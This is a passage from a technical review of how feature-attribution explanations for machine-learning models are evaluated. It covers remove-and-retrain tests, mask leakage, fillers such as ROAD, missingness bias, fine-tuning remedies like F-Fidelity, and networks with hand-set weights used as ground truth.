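The first answer is plausible for a large network that has learned most of the patterns in its data, but it is still an assumption. The third does not help with model A, because accuracy drops sharply once both features are gone, whichever we remove first. This shows that the features are redundant, but not which one the model used.

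Hooker and colleagues accept that ROAR fails for models that ignore some features, such as a decision stump (a decision tree with only one question). For such models, they recommend masking the ignored features before retraining. This would work for model A, because with x₂ masked from the start, removing x₁ would destroy the accuracy. But the tester would already have to know that the model ignores x₂, which is the kind of thing an attribution is supposed to reveal. Hooker and colleagues do not expect this difficulty with deep networks, in which every feature can contribute to the output. A deep network may still give very little weight to one of two redundant features.

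### When the shape of the hole reveals the class

Retraining also teaches the new model what the holes look like, and their shape or position may reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, but after the tester removes the object, a retrained model can still tell which side it was on from the position of the hole.

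Suppose each image is a row of four pixels, one white (1) and three black (0), and its class is the half of the row, left or right, that contains the white pixel. The average pixel value is 0.25. A perfect attribution ranks the white pixel first, so the tester removes it.

| Original image | Class | White pixel replaced with the average | White pixel replaced to match its neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
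| 1, 0, 0, 0 | left | 0.25, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | left | 0, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | right | 0, 0, 0.25, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | right | 0, 0, 0, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With the average as the filler, a retrained model still classifies every image correctly because it learns that 0.25 marks the masked location. The perfect attribution therefore gets the worst possible ROAR score. With the filler that matches the neighbors, all four images look the same and accuracy falls to 50 percent, as it should. Outlines can cause the same problem. If an attribution marks a giraffe exactly, removing the giraffe leaves a gray giraffe-shaped hole.

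Rong and colleagues analyze this leakage using mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures in bits how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. The more information a masked image x′ holds about the class C, the more accurate a retrained model can usually be. With two equally common classes, for example, half a bit of information allows a best accuracy of between 75 and 89 percent. If M is the mask, meaning the set of removed positions, then

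I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side determines the result of the test. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixel values reveal about the class once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third term is what the mask would add once the masked image is known, and it cancels the second term if the image hides the mask well.

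In the four-pixel example, the mask fully reveals the class, which is one bit of information. If the filler is the average, the masked image shows exactly where the mask was, and the equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1 − 0. If the filler matches the neighboring pixels, the masked image reveals nothing, and the equation becomes 0 = 0 + 1 − 1.

To measure the leakage on real images, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. For CIFAR-10 and the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 85 percent for a network trained on the full images. A second small network could tell almost perfectly which pixels the tester had replaced with the average color, so the masks could be recovered from the masked images. In this setting, a retrained model could therefore classify most images using only the masks.

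In tests that keep the top-ranked pixels, higher accuracy is better, so leakage raises an attribution's score instead of lowering it. Rong and colleagues describe an attribution that masks from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. It gives no information about which features matter, but it gets a perfect score because a retrained model can predict the class from the mask.

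### ROAD: filling pixels from their neighbors

Rong and colleagues' solution is a filler that makes the mask hard to see. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of the eight pixels around it:

missing pixel = (1/6) × (sum of the 4 direct neighbors) + (1/12) × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbors) + a little random noise

If the direct neighbors are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones are all 0.3, the new pixel is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before the noise is added. When neighboring pixels are also missing, each missing pixel contributes an equation like this, and a computer solves them together. The noise keeps a network from recognizing filled pixels as exact averages.

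This filler made the results much more consistent. The table gives rank correlations between rankings of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Average color | Filled from neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
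| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it hardly changed the rankings with the new filler, and they called the resulting test ROAD ("remove and debias"). ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. Without retraining, the test uses the same model that the attribution explains, which answers the main objection to ROAR.

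ROAD is an ordinary masking test with a better filler. Like inpainting, this filler can restore what the tester removed. Isolated pixels are especially easy to restore because neighboring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89.

The gain in consistency also depended on the dataset. On Food-101, the filler raised the correlation between the two removal orders from −0.26 to 0.26 with retraining, but lowered it from 0.32 to −0.03 without retraining, the setting ROAD uses. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were often very close there, so small differences could change the ranking. They also doubt that perfect agreement between the orders is desirable, because a method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

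### Blurring an attribution map can improve its score

Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the model. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Yet Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring usually improves a map's score on the retraining test. They tried two filters on nine kinds of maps, three datasets and three removal rates, which gave 81 comparisons per filter. The Gaussian filter replaces each value in the map with a weighted average of the values around it, and the maximum filter replaces it with the highest value nearby.

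| Test | Improved by the maximum filter | Improved by the Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

They also prove that the score can improve even when processing removes all of the map's information about the model. In their example, the label depends only on x₁, and the original map marks either x₁ or x₂, depending on the model and the explanation method. The processed map always marks x₁, regardless of the model. Masking x₁ removes the only informative feature, so accuracy falls to chance and ROAR gives the processed map the best possible score.

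On real images, blurring seems to help because it joins scattered pixels into solid regions. Song and colleagues tested this on CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs, using two kinds of random mask. A retrained model reached 71 percent accuracy when half of the image was removed as scattered pixels, but 28 percent when half was removed as one solid rectangle. With 90 percent removed, the figures were 62 and 5 percent. Neither mask contains any information about a model, so maps that form solid regions can easily beat the random pixels that ROAR usually uses for comparison.

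Without retraining, scattered holes did more damage than solid ones, but a retrained network can learn to fill in missing pixels from nearby ones. Retraining seems to have replaced a bias toward speckled maps with a bias toward smooth ones. This may also partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which removed whole objects, did well.

Song and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, which is how much scores differ between neighboring pixels. Across their datasets and removal rates, a linear fit to total variation accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the differences in ROAR accuracy between methods. Grad-CAM's maps are already smooth, and blurring them had no consistent effect.

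A map sometimes deserves the better score it gets after blurring. If it is right on average but noisy, combining neighboring attributions may give a more accurate ranking, even though it adds no information. The rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias because they contained no information to begin with. Song and colleagues would keep ROAR but recommend reporting total variation next to its scores.

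### Rankings across more models and datasets

Rong and colleagues developed ROAD with two networks and two datasets. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) compared eight attribution methods more widely, in 26 test cases that combined six convolutional networks, four datasets and both removal orders. They first ran masking tests without retraining, and counted two rankings as strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8.

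Rankings were strongly correlated in 2 of 18 comparisons when only the network changed, in 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed, and in none of the nine comparisons between the two removal orders. The rankings were stable only across different training stages of the same network.

Duan and colleagues then used ROAD on four of the cases, which combined two networks and datasets with both removal orders. Again, no pair of rankings was strongly correlated, and they conclude that ROAD is no more consistent than simple masking once the models and datasets vary more. Four cases are few for such a general conclusion. Some of the variation may also reflect real differences, since a method can be faithful for one network and unfaithful for another. Such differences are less likely to explain the disagreement between removal orders, because the network, the images and the attributions are the same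 in both.

Their remedy, called Meta-Rank, combines all 26 rankings into one score per method. The scores κ fit the equation

κ(p) − κ(q) = log [P / (1 − P)]

as closely as possible for every pair of methods p and q, where P is the share of test cases in which p beats q. Gradient times input came first with 2.32, integrated gradients second with 2.07, and an older method called deconvolution last with −3.97. Duan and colleagues expect the effects of unfamiliar inputs to cancel out over many varied cases. They would if the errors differed randomly from case to case. But if masking favors maps of a certain shape on most networks, averaging will preserve that bias.

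### Negative scores and the Sign issue

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason for ROAR's poor results. A feature can have a negative attribution score when it counts against the predicted class, usually because it supports another class. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so those with strongly negative scores remain, and a retrained model can use them to identify the class. The paper calls this the Sign issue. An extended version with the same title (2025) includes an example where the pixels left from a handwritten 7 form a 1.

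Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of sparrow and finch photographs, and striped wings appear in 30 percent of the sparrow photographs and 60 percent of the finch photographs. A striped wing is then evidence for "finch". It gets a positive score in the finch photographs, where ROAR removes it, and a negative score in the sparrow photographs, where ROAR leaves it. Masking therefore raises the sparrows' share of the visible striped wings from one third to 100 percent, so a retrained model can learn that a striped wing means "sparrow". The mutual information between striped wings and the class rises from 0.07 to 0.17 bits.

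Cai and colleagues state as a theorem that such features always become more informative, but their proof relies on an approximation and the theorem is not true in general. For example, with three equally common classes, a feature might appear in 10 percent of the first class, all of the second and none of the third. Removing it from the second class lowers its information about the first from 0.125 to 0.055 bits. The Sign issue can therefore distort a ROAR score, but the size of the distortion depends on the data.

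A correct attribution can also give negative scores to parts of the object itself. A classifier usually converts its raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a feature can raise a class's raw score but lower its probability. Suppose a patch of fur raises the raw score for "dog" from 2 to 3 and the raw score for "wolf" from 1 to 4. With only these two classes, the probability of "dog" falls from 0.73 to 0.27. An attribution for that probability should give the fur a negative score, so ROAR would leave the fur in the picture.

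One remedy is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Squaring the scores also removes the sign, which may be why it helped the basic methods in Hooker and colleagues' experiments.

### Keeping the top-ranked features

Cai and colleagues prefer the reverse test, keep-and-retrain (KEAR), which removes the lowest-scoring features first and retrains the model on the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better attribution. They argue that ROAR is too strict, because accuracy falls only if an attribution identifies all the informative features, including those the original model never used. KEAR tests only whether the top-ranked features are useful.

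They also propose two versions that need less computation. KAFT ("keep and fine-tune") starts from the explained model and continues its training on masked versions of 20 percent of the training images. KAFT-C updates only the last layer. It uses 10 percent of the images and a tenth as many training rounds as KEAR, so it runs about 100 times faster.

The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with 90 percent of the features removed. The original model's accuracy was 94.43 percent.

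| Method | ROAR (lower is better) | KEAR (higher is better) | KAFT (higher is better) | KAFT-C (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.34 | 63.34 | 42.17 | 19.12 |
| Gradient | 74.05 | 72.58 | 46.35 | 19.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 84.16 | 83.45 | 62.52 | 23.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 79.54 | 83.86 | 69.99 | 31.57 |

All three methods did worse than random on ROAR and better than random on the other tests. Integrated gradients came first on all three keep tests, though on KEAR its lead over SmoothGrad was within the variation between runs. It also led on MNIST and STL10, a collection of small photographs.

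The same reversal appears in Hooker and colleagues' data. When they kept only the top-ranked 10 percent of pixels, the gradient method and integrated gradients beat the random ranking by 4 to 25 points on the three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared, which had done so well when pixels were removed, did worse than either. The finding that basic methods are no better than random therefore holds for removing pixels but not for keeping them.

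Hooker and colleagues gave little weight to the test that keeps the top-ranked features and removes the rest, because most methods got similar scores on it. In the extended version of their paper, Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison mixed signed maps with squared ones. Removal leaves features with negative attributions in place only when the maps are signed. This exaggerates the differences between methods on ROAR (remove and retrain) and makes the keeping test look weak by comparison.

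Keep tests have their own weakness, because mask leakage raises a method's score. Unlike a random mask, which reveals nothing about the class, an attribution mask may reveal a lot, so part of the method's lead over random masks could come from the shape of its masks. Cai and colleagues do not measure how much.

KAFT-C retrains only the last layer, so it stays closest to the explained model. This reduces the main objection to retraining, but the other layers have never processed masked images, so the problem of unfamiliar input partly returns. With random masks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63 percent after full retraining and 19 percent with KAFT-C. The masked images held the same information in both cases, so at least some of the difference probably comes from unfamiliar input.

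### Is agreement with theory good evidence for a test?

Cai and colleagues chose the three attribution methods because they expected a particular ranking. In their view, integrated gradients should come first because it compares the input with an explicit reference for missing features, and SmoothGrad should beat the plain gradient because it averages out noise. The keep tests mostly produced this ranking and ROAR did not, which Cai and colleagues take as evidence for the keep tests.

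They then compared six methods on ImageNet by the area between two accuracy curves, where a larger area is better. One curve shows accuracy on KAFT-C, and the other shows accuracy after they removed the features with the largest scores of either sign and retrained the last layer.

| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
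| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Expected gradients averages over many reference images, and smoothed integrated gradients adds noise along the path from the reference. On SwinT, a type of vision transformer, integrated gradients did only slightly better than random selection. Keeping the 10 percent of features it ranked highest gave 9.9 percent accuracy, compared with 8.0 percent for random features and 42.9 percent for smoothed integrated gradients.

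Cai and colleagues look for the cause in the attribution method. The slope may be close to zero along much of the path from the reference to the image, so that the average misses the part where the output changes. Interactions between features can also hide their influence. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps the two features equal, so both slopes are zero throughout and both features score zero. But changing either feature alone would change the output. Noise moves the path off this line, which may be why the smoothed version did well.

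These explanations are plausible, but they leave unclear what result would count against the test. Cai and colleagues credited the test when integrated gradients ranked first and blamed the method when it failed, although a fault in the test could also have caused the failure.

The expected order is itself uncertain. Integrated gradients has attractive mathematical properties, such as scores that add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the reference, but these do not guarantee that it ranks features correctly. Gevaert and colleagues found that methods with strong theoretical foundations did not always beat methods that needed less computation. Integrated gradients also had an advantage over SmoothGrad and the gradient method here, because its reference value was the same one the test used to replace removed features.

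Agreement with theory is therefore weak evidence. It would be stronger if several well-founded predictions agreed with the test, and if the method and the test used different fillers. Testing on a model with known behavior is more informative. On model A, KEAR fails as ROAR does, because a retrained model is perfectly accurate whether the tester keeps x₁ or x₂. KAFT-C could do better if the model were a deep network whose earlier layers passed on x₁ and discarded x₂. Retraining the last layer could not recover x₂, so only the attribution that ranked x₁ first would score well.

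## Preparing a model for missing inputs

Retraining tests require a new model for every attribution method. An alternative is to use one model that can handle missing inputs, either because of its design or because it was trained on incomplete inputs. If the model responds sensibly when part of its input is absent, a fall in confidence is better evidence that the missing part mattered.

### How blacked-out patches skew predictions

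Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied what they call missingness bias, a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by how absent features are represented. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the classes ResNet-50 predicted. Its predictions were spread roughly evenly over the classes when the photographs were intact, but shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, when half of each photograph was blacked out. A grid of black squares resembles a crossword, so the model seems to have been classifying the mask.

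ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to its content. Filling the patches with average or random colors caused similar problems. Blurring caused less bias, but some of the blurred images were still recognizable.

The bias also affects LIME, which computes its scores by hiding patches. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different filler colors and compared the patches it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, explanations of the same image agreed hardly more than random explanations would.

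They then removed the patches ranked highest by each of four explanations: the model's own LIME explanation, one from the same architecture trained with a different seed, one from a vision transformer, and a random one. On ResNet-50, removing the patches changed the predictions at about the same rate for all four. Either the LIME explanations were no better than random, or they were better and the test could not detect it.

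For a ResNet-50 trained on images with half of the patches blacked out, the model's own LIME explanation did best on the test. Both the explanation and the test used this new model, so the result doesn't show whether the explanation or the test had been at fault before.

### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

A vision transformer can process an image with patches missing, so the tester needs no filler. It works in two stages:

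1. It cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position.
2. Its attention layers combine the tokens into a prediction. These layers accept any number of tokens.

The tester deletes tokens between the two stages. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 196 patches, so deleting 50 leaves 146, each with its original position. This doesn't work with ResNet-50 because its filters slide across a complete grid of pixels.

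The vision transformer that Jain and colleagues tested often kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one, such as a sea slug in place of a flatworm. In the LIME test, masking based on the model's own explanation changed the most predictions, followed by masking based on the explanation from a different seed. Masking based on the random explanation or the one from ResNet-50 changed few predictions.

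Dropping patches accounts for only part of this improvement, since the transformer was already much less biased than ResNet-50 when both received blacked-out images. An image with dropped patches is still a new kind of input for a model trained on complete images. To test whether this mattered, Jain and colleagues trained another transformer with half of the patches dropped, and it behaved much like the original.

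*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared this kind of removal with ordinary fillers on breast MRI scans. It removed patches with an attention mask, which stops the transformer from using them. The table shows deletion areas, where lower is better.

| Removal | Random order | Best attribution method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value far below the normal range ("black") | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.009 |
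| Value far above the normal range ("white") | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| The scan's own lowest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention mask | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

With black patches, the best method was barely distinguishable from a random order. The attention mask separated the two most clearly, so the paper recommends it. But filling patches with the scan's own lowest value produced nearly as large a difference, so most of the problem with black was that its value was so extreme. The classifier was also right on only 57 percent of the 116 test scans.

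### MCal: correcting the output of a fixed model

MCal, the method in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, ICLR 2026), corrects the model's output without changing the model or the filler. In the paper's example, a classifier detects a tumor in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" when irrelevant regions are masked, even though the tumor is still visible.

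They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class c:

bias = Σ q(c) × log [q(c) / p(c)], summed over the classes,

where p(c) is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share of masked inputs. If a model predicts "tumor" for half of the intact scans but only 10 percent of the masked ones, the bias is 0.1 × log 0.2 + 0.9 × log 1.8 = 0.37. It is zero when the shares are equal.

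MCal adds one linear layer after the model:

corrected scores = Wz + b

Here z is the list of raw class scores, W is a square matrix and b is a list of constants. The layer learns to make the corrected prediction for a masked input match the model's prediction for the intact input. With four classes, it has only 20 numbers to learn. The training objective is convex, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior local optimum, and fitting takes seconds. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masking rate, because the bias changes with the amount masked.

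On chest X-rays, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Fine-tuning the model on masked images reduced it to 0.027. Giving the vision transformer an attention mask, as Jain and colleagues recommend, reduced it only to 0.150, so this remedy may not work as well on every dataset. On a table of breast cancer data, a decision-tree model's built-in support for missing values raised the bias from 0.102 to 0.213.

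MCal leads partly because it uses a separate correction for each masking rate. A single correction for all rates usually did worse than retraining.

### Does a corrected output make the explanation faithful?

A model can have no missingness bias by this measure and still respond badly to masked inputs. Suppose that Model B from the earlier example, which computes 3x₁ − 2x₂, predicts one class when its output is positive and the other when it is negative, and that the tester sets one feature at a time to zero.

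| Masked input | Prediction for the intact input | Model B's output after masking |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | positive | −2 |
| (1, 0) | positive | 3 |
| (0, −1) | negative | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | negative | −3 |

Half of the masked outputs are positive and half are negative, as with the intact inputs, so the bias is zero. But masking x₁ reverses the prediction both times, even though x₂ still holds all the information about the class.

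A linear correction can't fix this, because it can only move the cutoff between the classes or swap the two sides. The outputs, in order, are −3, −2, 2 and 3, and the right answers are negative, positive, negative and positive, so no single cutoff separates the classes. A linear correction works when masking shifts all predictions in the same direction, as in the brain scan example, but not when the error depends on which feature is missing.

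Sridhar and colleagues tested explanations on brain scans. LIME and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, got better sufficiency scores with the corrected model, meaning that the top-ranked patches alone came closer to reproducing the original confidence. The model's "sensitivity" to losing those patches also fell, which they count as an improvement in robustness. But their formula for sensitivity is the same as the one for comprehensiveness, and a lower comprehensiveness score counts against an explanation.

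MCal's training objective would lower both scores regardless of the explanation's quality. It trains the corrected model to repeat its original prediction whichever patches are missing. If this training succeeded completely, hiding any set of patches would barely change the prediction, and even a random explanation would have good sufficiency. The better sufficiency scores are therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

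Correcting a language model's output on one medical exam question raised LIME's score for "hematuria", a clinically relevant symptom. This makes the explanation more plausible, but Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that its faithfulness needs further testing.

### Counterfactual Training

The developer can also include masked inputs in the training data. Hase and colleagues propose this as a remedy for masking results that depend on the random seed, and call it Counterfactual Training. For each batch of training texts, the developer does the following:

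1. Copy every text in the batch.
2. In each copy, keep a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words and mask the rest.
3. Train the model on the originals and the copies together, with the same correct answers for both.

The masks are random because computing real attributions throughout training would take too long.

The two-feature example shows why this can remove the influence of the starting weights. On the original data, any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Adding a masked copy of each example, with half of the copies missing x₁ and half missing x₂, changes the average squared error (up to a constant factor) to

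(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)².

This has a single minimum, at w₁ = w₂ = 0.6, so training reaches the same model from any starting weights. Masking either feature of (1, 1) lowers the output from 1.2 to 0.6. A more flexible model could fit all the targets exactly, and its output would stay at 1 when either feature was masked. The output would be unchanged, as with inpainting, but here that would correctly reflect that the model can use either feature.

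Across six text datasets, Counterfactual Training lowered accuracy on intact texts by 0.7 percentage points on average. It raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between fillers. The higher accuracy is only indirect evidence that the seed matters less.

The new training also changed the masking scores. The table gives results in percentage points for SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Random search tries many selections of words and keeps the one with the best score.

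| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model (lower is better) | Sufficiency, Counterfactual Training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |

The −1.54 means the ordinary model was slightly more confident with only the selected words than with the whole text. After Counterfactual Training, the model lost 15.38 points of confidence even with the best selection. Integrated gradients improved on both measures, so the change did not affect all methods equally. On the other datasets, sufficiency under random search changed little.

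Hase and colleagues warn against preferring the ordinary model because its explanations score better. If the high scores come from inputs that training never covered, they are weak evidence of what the model has learned.

### Models built to make faithfulness measurable

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend this idea to any amount of masking. When fine-tuning RoBERTa, they left half of every batch intact and masked a random share of each text in the other half, from 0% to 100%. RoBERTa's original training masks only a small part of each text, and fine-tuning on complete texts can make the model forget how to handle mask tokens.

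Across 16 datasets, this masked fine-tuning did not lower performance on intact text, but it took about twice as many passes through the data. The larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on two synthetic datasets.

Madsen and colleagues also tested the models on texts in which every word was masked, so that only the length remained. A reliable model should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Ordinary models did worse, while those with masked fine-tuning roughly matched this baseline.

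Random masks may still differ from the masks an attribution produces. Madsen and colleagues therefore test whether attribution-guided masks are familiar to the model. They record the model's internal values on randomly masked validation texts, then calculate how unusual the values are when an attribution chooses the words to mask. Only the models with masked fine-tuning consistently passed. Passing doesn't prove that the masks were familiar, only that the test found no evidence they weren't.

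To score an attribution method, they mask the top-ranked words in steps, recomputing the attribution each time because masking one word can make another more important. The score is the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking, so a higher score is better. On film reviews:

| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4% |
| Masking one word at a time | 51.6% |
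| Integrated gradients | 31.8% |
| Gradient | 12.2% |
| Gradient times input | −3.7% |

The two best methods both use the mask token, as the test does, and beam search directly looks for the masking order with the best score. Some of their lead may come from this overlap. But the model has learned to handle mask tokens, so their lead is less likely to come from its reaction to strange inputs.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness so that an attribution can be faithful only if the model's training covered the altered inputs that define the attribution.

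### F-Fidelity: fine-tuning a copy

When a model is already finished, a tester can fine-tune a copy of it. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, do this in a test that appeared at the 2025 ICLR conference:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on inputs with up to 10 percent of their features randomly masked.
2. Use the attribution method to select the top-ranked features of a test input.
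3. Mask a random half of the selected features, but never more than 10 percent of the whole input.
4. Repeat step 3 with 50 different random choices, and average the loss of accuracy.

For an image with 1,024 pixels, the limit is 102. If the attribution selects 512 pixels, half would be 256, which is over the limit, so the test masks a random 102 of the 512. This keeps the amount of masking within the range the copy was trained on. A companion test masks low-ranked features in the same way.

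On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, masking 10 percent of the pixels lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 73.23 to 41.81 percent, but lowered the fine-tuned copy's accuracy only from 73.10 to 72.97 percent. Language models needed fine-tuning less. Without it, the same amount of masking lowered one film-review classifier's accuracy only from 82.45 to 79.82 percent. Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler tests in such cases.

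Training on random masks also avoids the mask leakage that affects ROAR. Random masks are unrelated to the class, so the copy can't learn to predict the class from them. The masks used in the test depend on the attribution and may still carry information about the class, but the copy has not been trained to use it.

Using the same copy for every attribution method also saves time. Comparing two methods took 4,026 seconds, compared with 7,378 for ROAR.

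To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to an attribution map. A good test should give the noisier maps worse scores. They measured this with a rank correlation, where −1 means the test ordered the maps correctly and 1 means it reversed them. For Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, the correlation when masking top-ranked features was 0.81 for the ordinary test, 0.99 for ROAR and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. Random removal without fine-tuning scored 0.20, so random removal and fine-tuning both helped.

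The ordinary test and ROAR almost reversed the order. F-Fidelity got the direction right, but its order still contained errors. With maps from LayerCAM, a related method, its correlation was only −0.26.

### Which method avoids which limit

These methods share three potential problems. The model in use may not have been trained for missing inputs, a modified model may work differently from the original, and random masks may not prepare a model for the masks used in the test.

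| Method | Works on an existing model | Tests the model in use | Deals with attribution-guided masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping patches | Yes, for vision transformers | Yes | Not specifically |
| MCal | Yes, if raw scores are available | Only if the correction is also in use | No |
| Counterfactual Training | No, requires further training | Yes, if the developer deploys the trained model | No |
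| Masked fine-tuning | No, requires further training | Yes, if the developer deploys the trained model | Yes, with a statistical check |
| F-Fidelity | Yes, with access to the weights and suitable data | No, tests a copy | Partly, by masking a limited random selection |

An auditor examining a lender's existing credit model can't add masked inputs to its original training. F-Fidelity would let the auditor fine-tune a copy on masked inputs, but the copy may rely on different features. Model A outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. If we fine-tune a copy of A on masked inputs, the copy's weights move from (1, 0) towards (0.6, 0.6). In a masking test on the fully trained copy, the two features would appear equally important, although A uses only x₁.

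The copy would still classify every intact input as A does, so equal accuracy does not guarantee that two models use the same features. Light fine-tuning limits the change. Zheng and colleagues found that heavier masking during fine-tuning made the copy more robust but lowered its agreement with the original model, so they chose 10 percent masking as a compromise.

Random masks rarely look like the ones a good attribution produces. Suppose an object covers 20 of an image's 196 patches, and each patch has an even chance of being masked during training. The chance that a mask hides the whole object is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, and even then it would hide about half of the background too. But a mask based on an attribution that correctly identifies the object hides only those 20 patches. A model can therefore be accurate on randomly masked images and still respond erratically to the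 images in the test. The check by Madsen and colleagues addresses this problem by examining the masks that each attribution method produces.

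## Checking masking tests where the answer is known

Even if masked inputs are familiar to a model, a masking test may still rank attributions wrongly. To find out, someone has to know the correct ranking, so researchers build models whose workings they know and use them to test the tests:

1. Build a model and record which features it uses.
2. Run several attribution methods on it, and rank them by how well they match that record.
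3. Rank the same methods with a masking test.
4. Compare the two rankings.

A simpler version needs only one explanation that is correct by construction. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) used decision trees trained on pictures of circles, squares and crosses. A decision tree predicts by checking single features in turn, so the correct explanation of each prediction was the set of pixels the tree had checked. A sound test should give this explanation a perfect score, but the best of four tests was 30 percent off. The tests fell short even on pictures with black backgrounds, where black patches look fairly natural, so unfamiliar inputs are probably not the only cause.

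Part of the gap may come from the explanation. A tree that tests whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5 follows the same branch for 0.2 as for black, so masking a pixel that the tree used may not change the prediction. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also weighted each pixel by how well the test on it had separated the training data, which can differ from the pixel's effect on one prediction.

### Why designing the data is not enough

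Another approach is to alter a dataset so that one feature must matter and then train an ordinary network on it, as in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. But the network may learn something other than what the designer intended, as with Hooker and colleagues' 16-feature dataset.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, show this with a dataset of just two images. One has a rectangle in the center and a smaller one near the top left edge. The other has a round object in the center and another near the lower right edge. A trained network classified both images correctly, and still did so when given only the objects near the edges. Given only the central objects, it did no better than guessing. An attribution that highlighted the central objects would have matched the design of the data but misdescribed how the network classified the images.

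### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights themselves. Their main network finds the most common color in an image, not counting the background. Each image has four patches, each a different color, on a dark gray background (RGB 20, 20, 20). The network detects each color, counts its pixels and converts the counts into probabilities.

The detector uses the standard operation ReLU(z), which returns z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers,

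above(x, i) = ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)

is 1 when x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The difference above(x, N − 1) − above(x, N) is then 1 only when x equals N. Three such checks, one each for red, green and blue, identify a color:

match = ReLU(red check + green check + blue check − 2).

For the orange (255, 127, 0), a pixel of exactly that color gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. A pixel with the value (255, 127, 1) fails the blue check and gives 0.

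The design determines the correct attribution, which is 1 for every pixel of the winning color, −1 for every pixel of any other patch color, and 0 for the background.

Zhang and colleagues added channels that switch on for any color other than the patch colors and the background, to imitate how a trained network reacts to unfamiliar inputs. These channels are randomly connected to the counting stage. The network still classifies every normal image correctly, but an unexpected color disturbs its counts. The masking tests used black as a filler, which has this effect even though it looks almost the same as the background.

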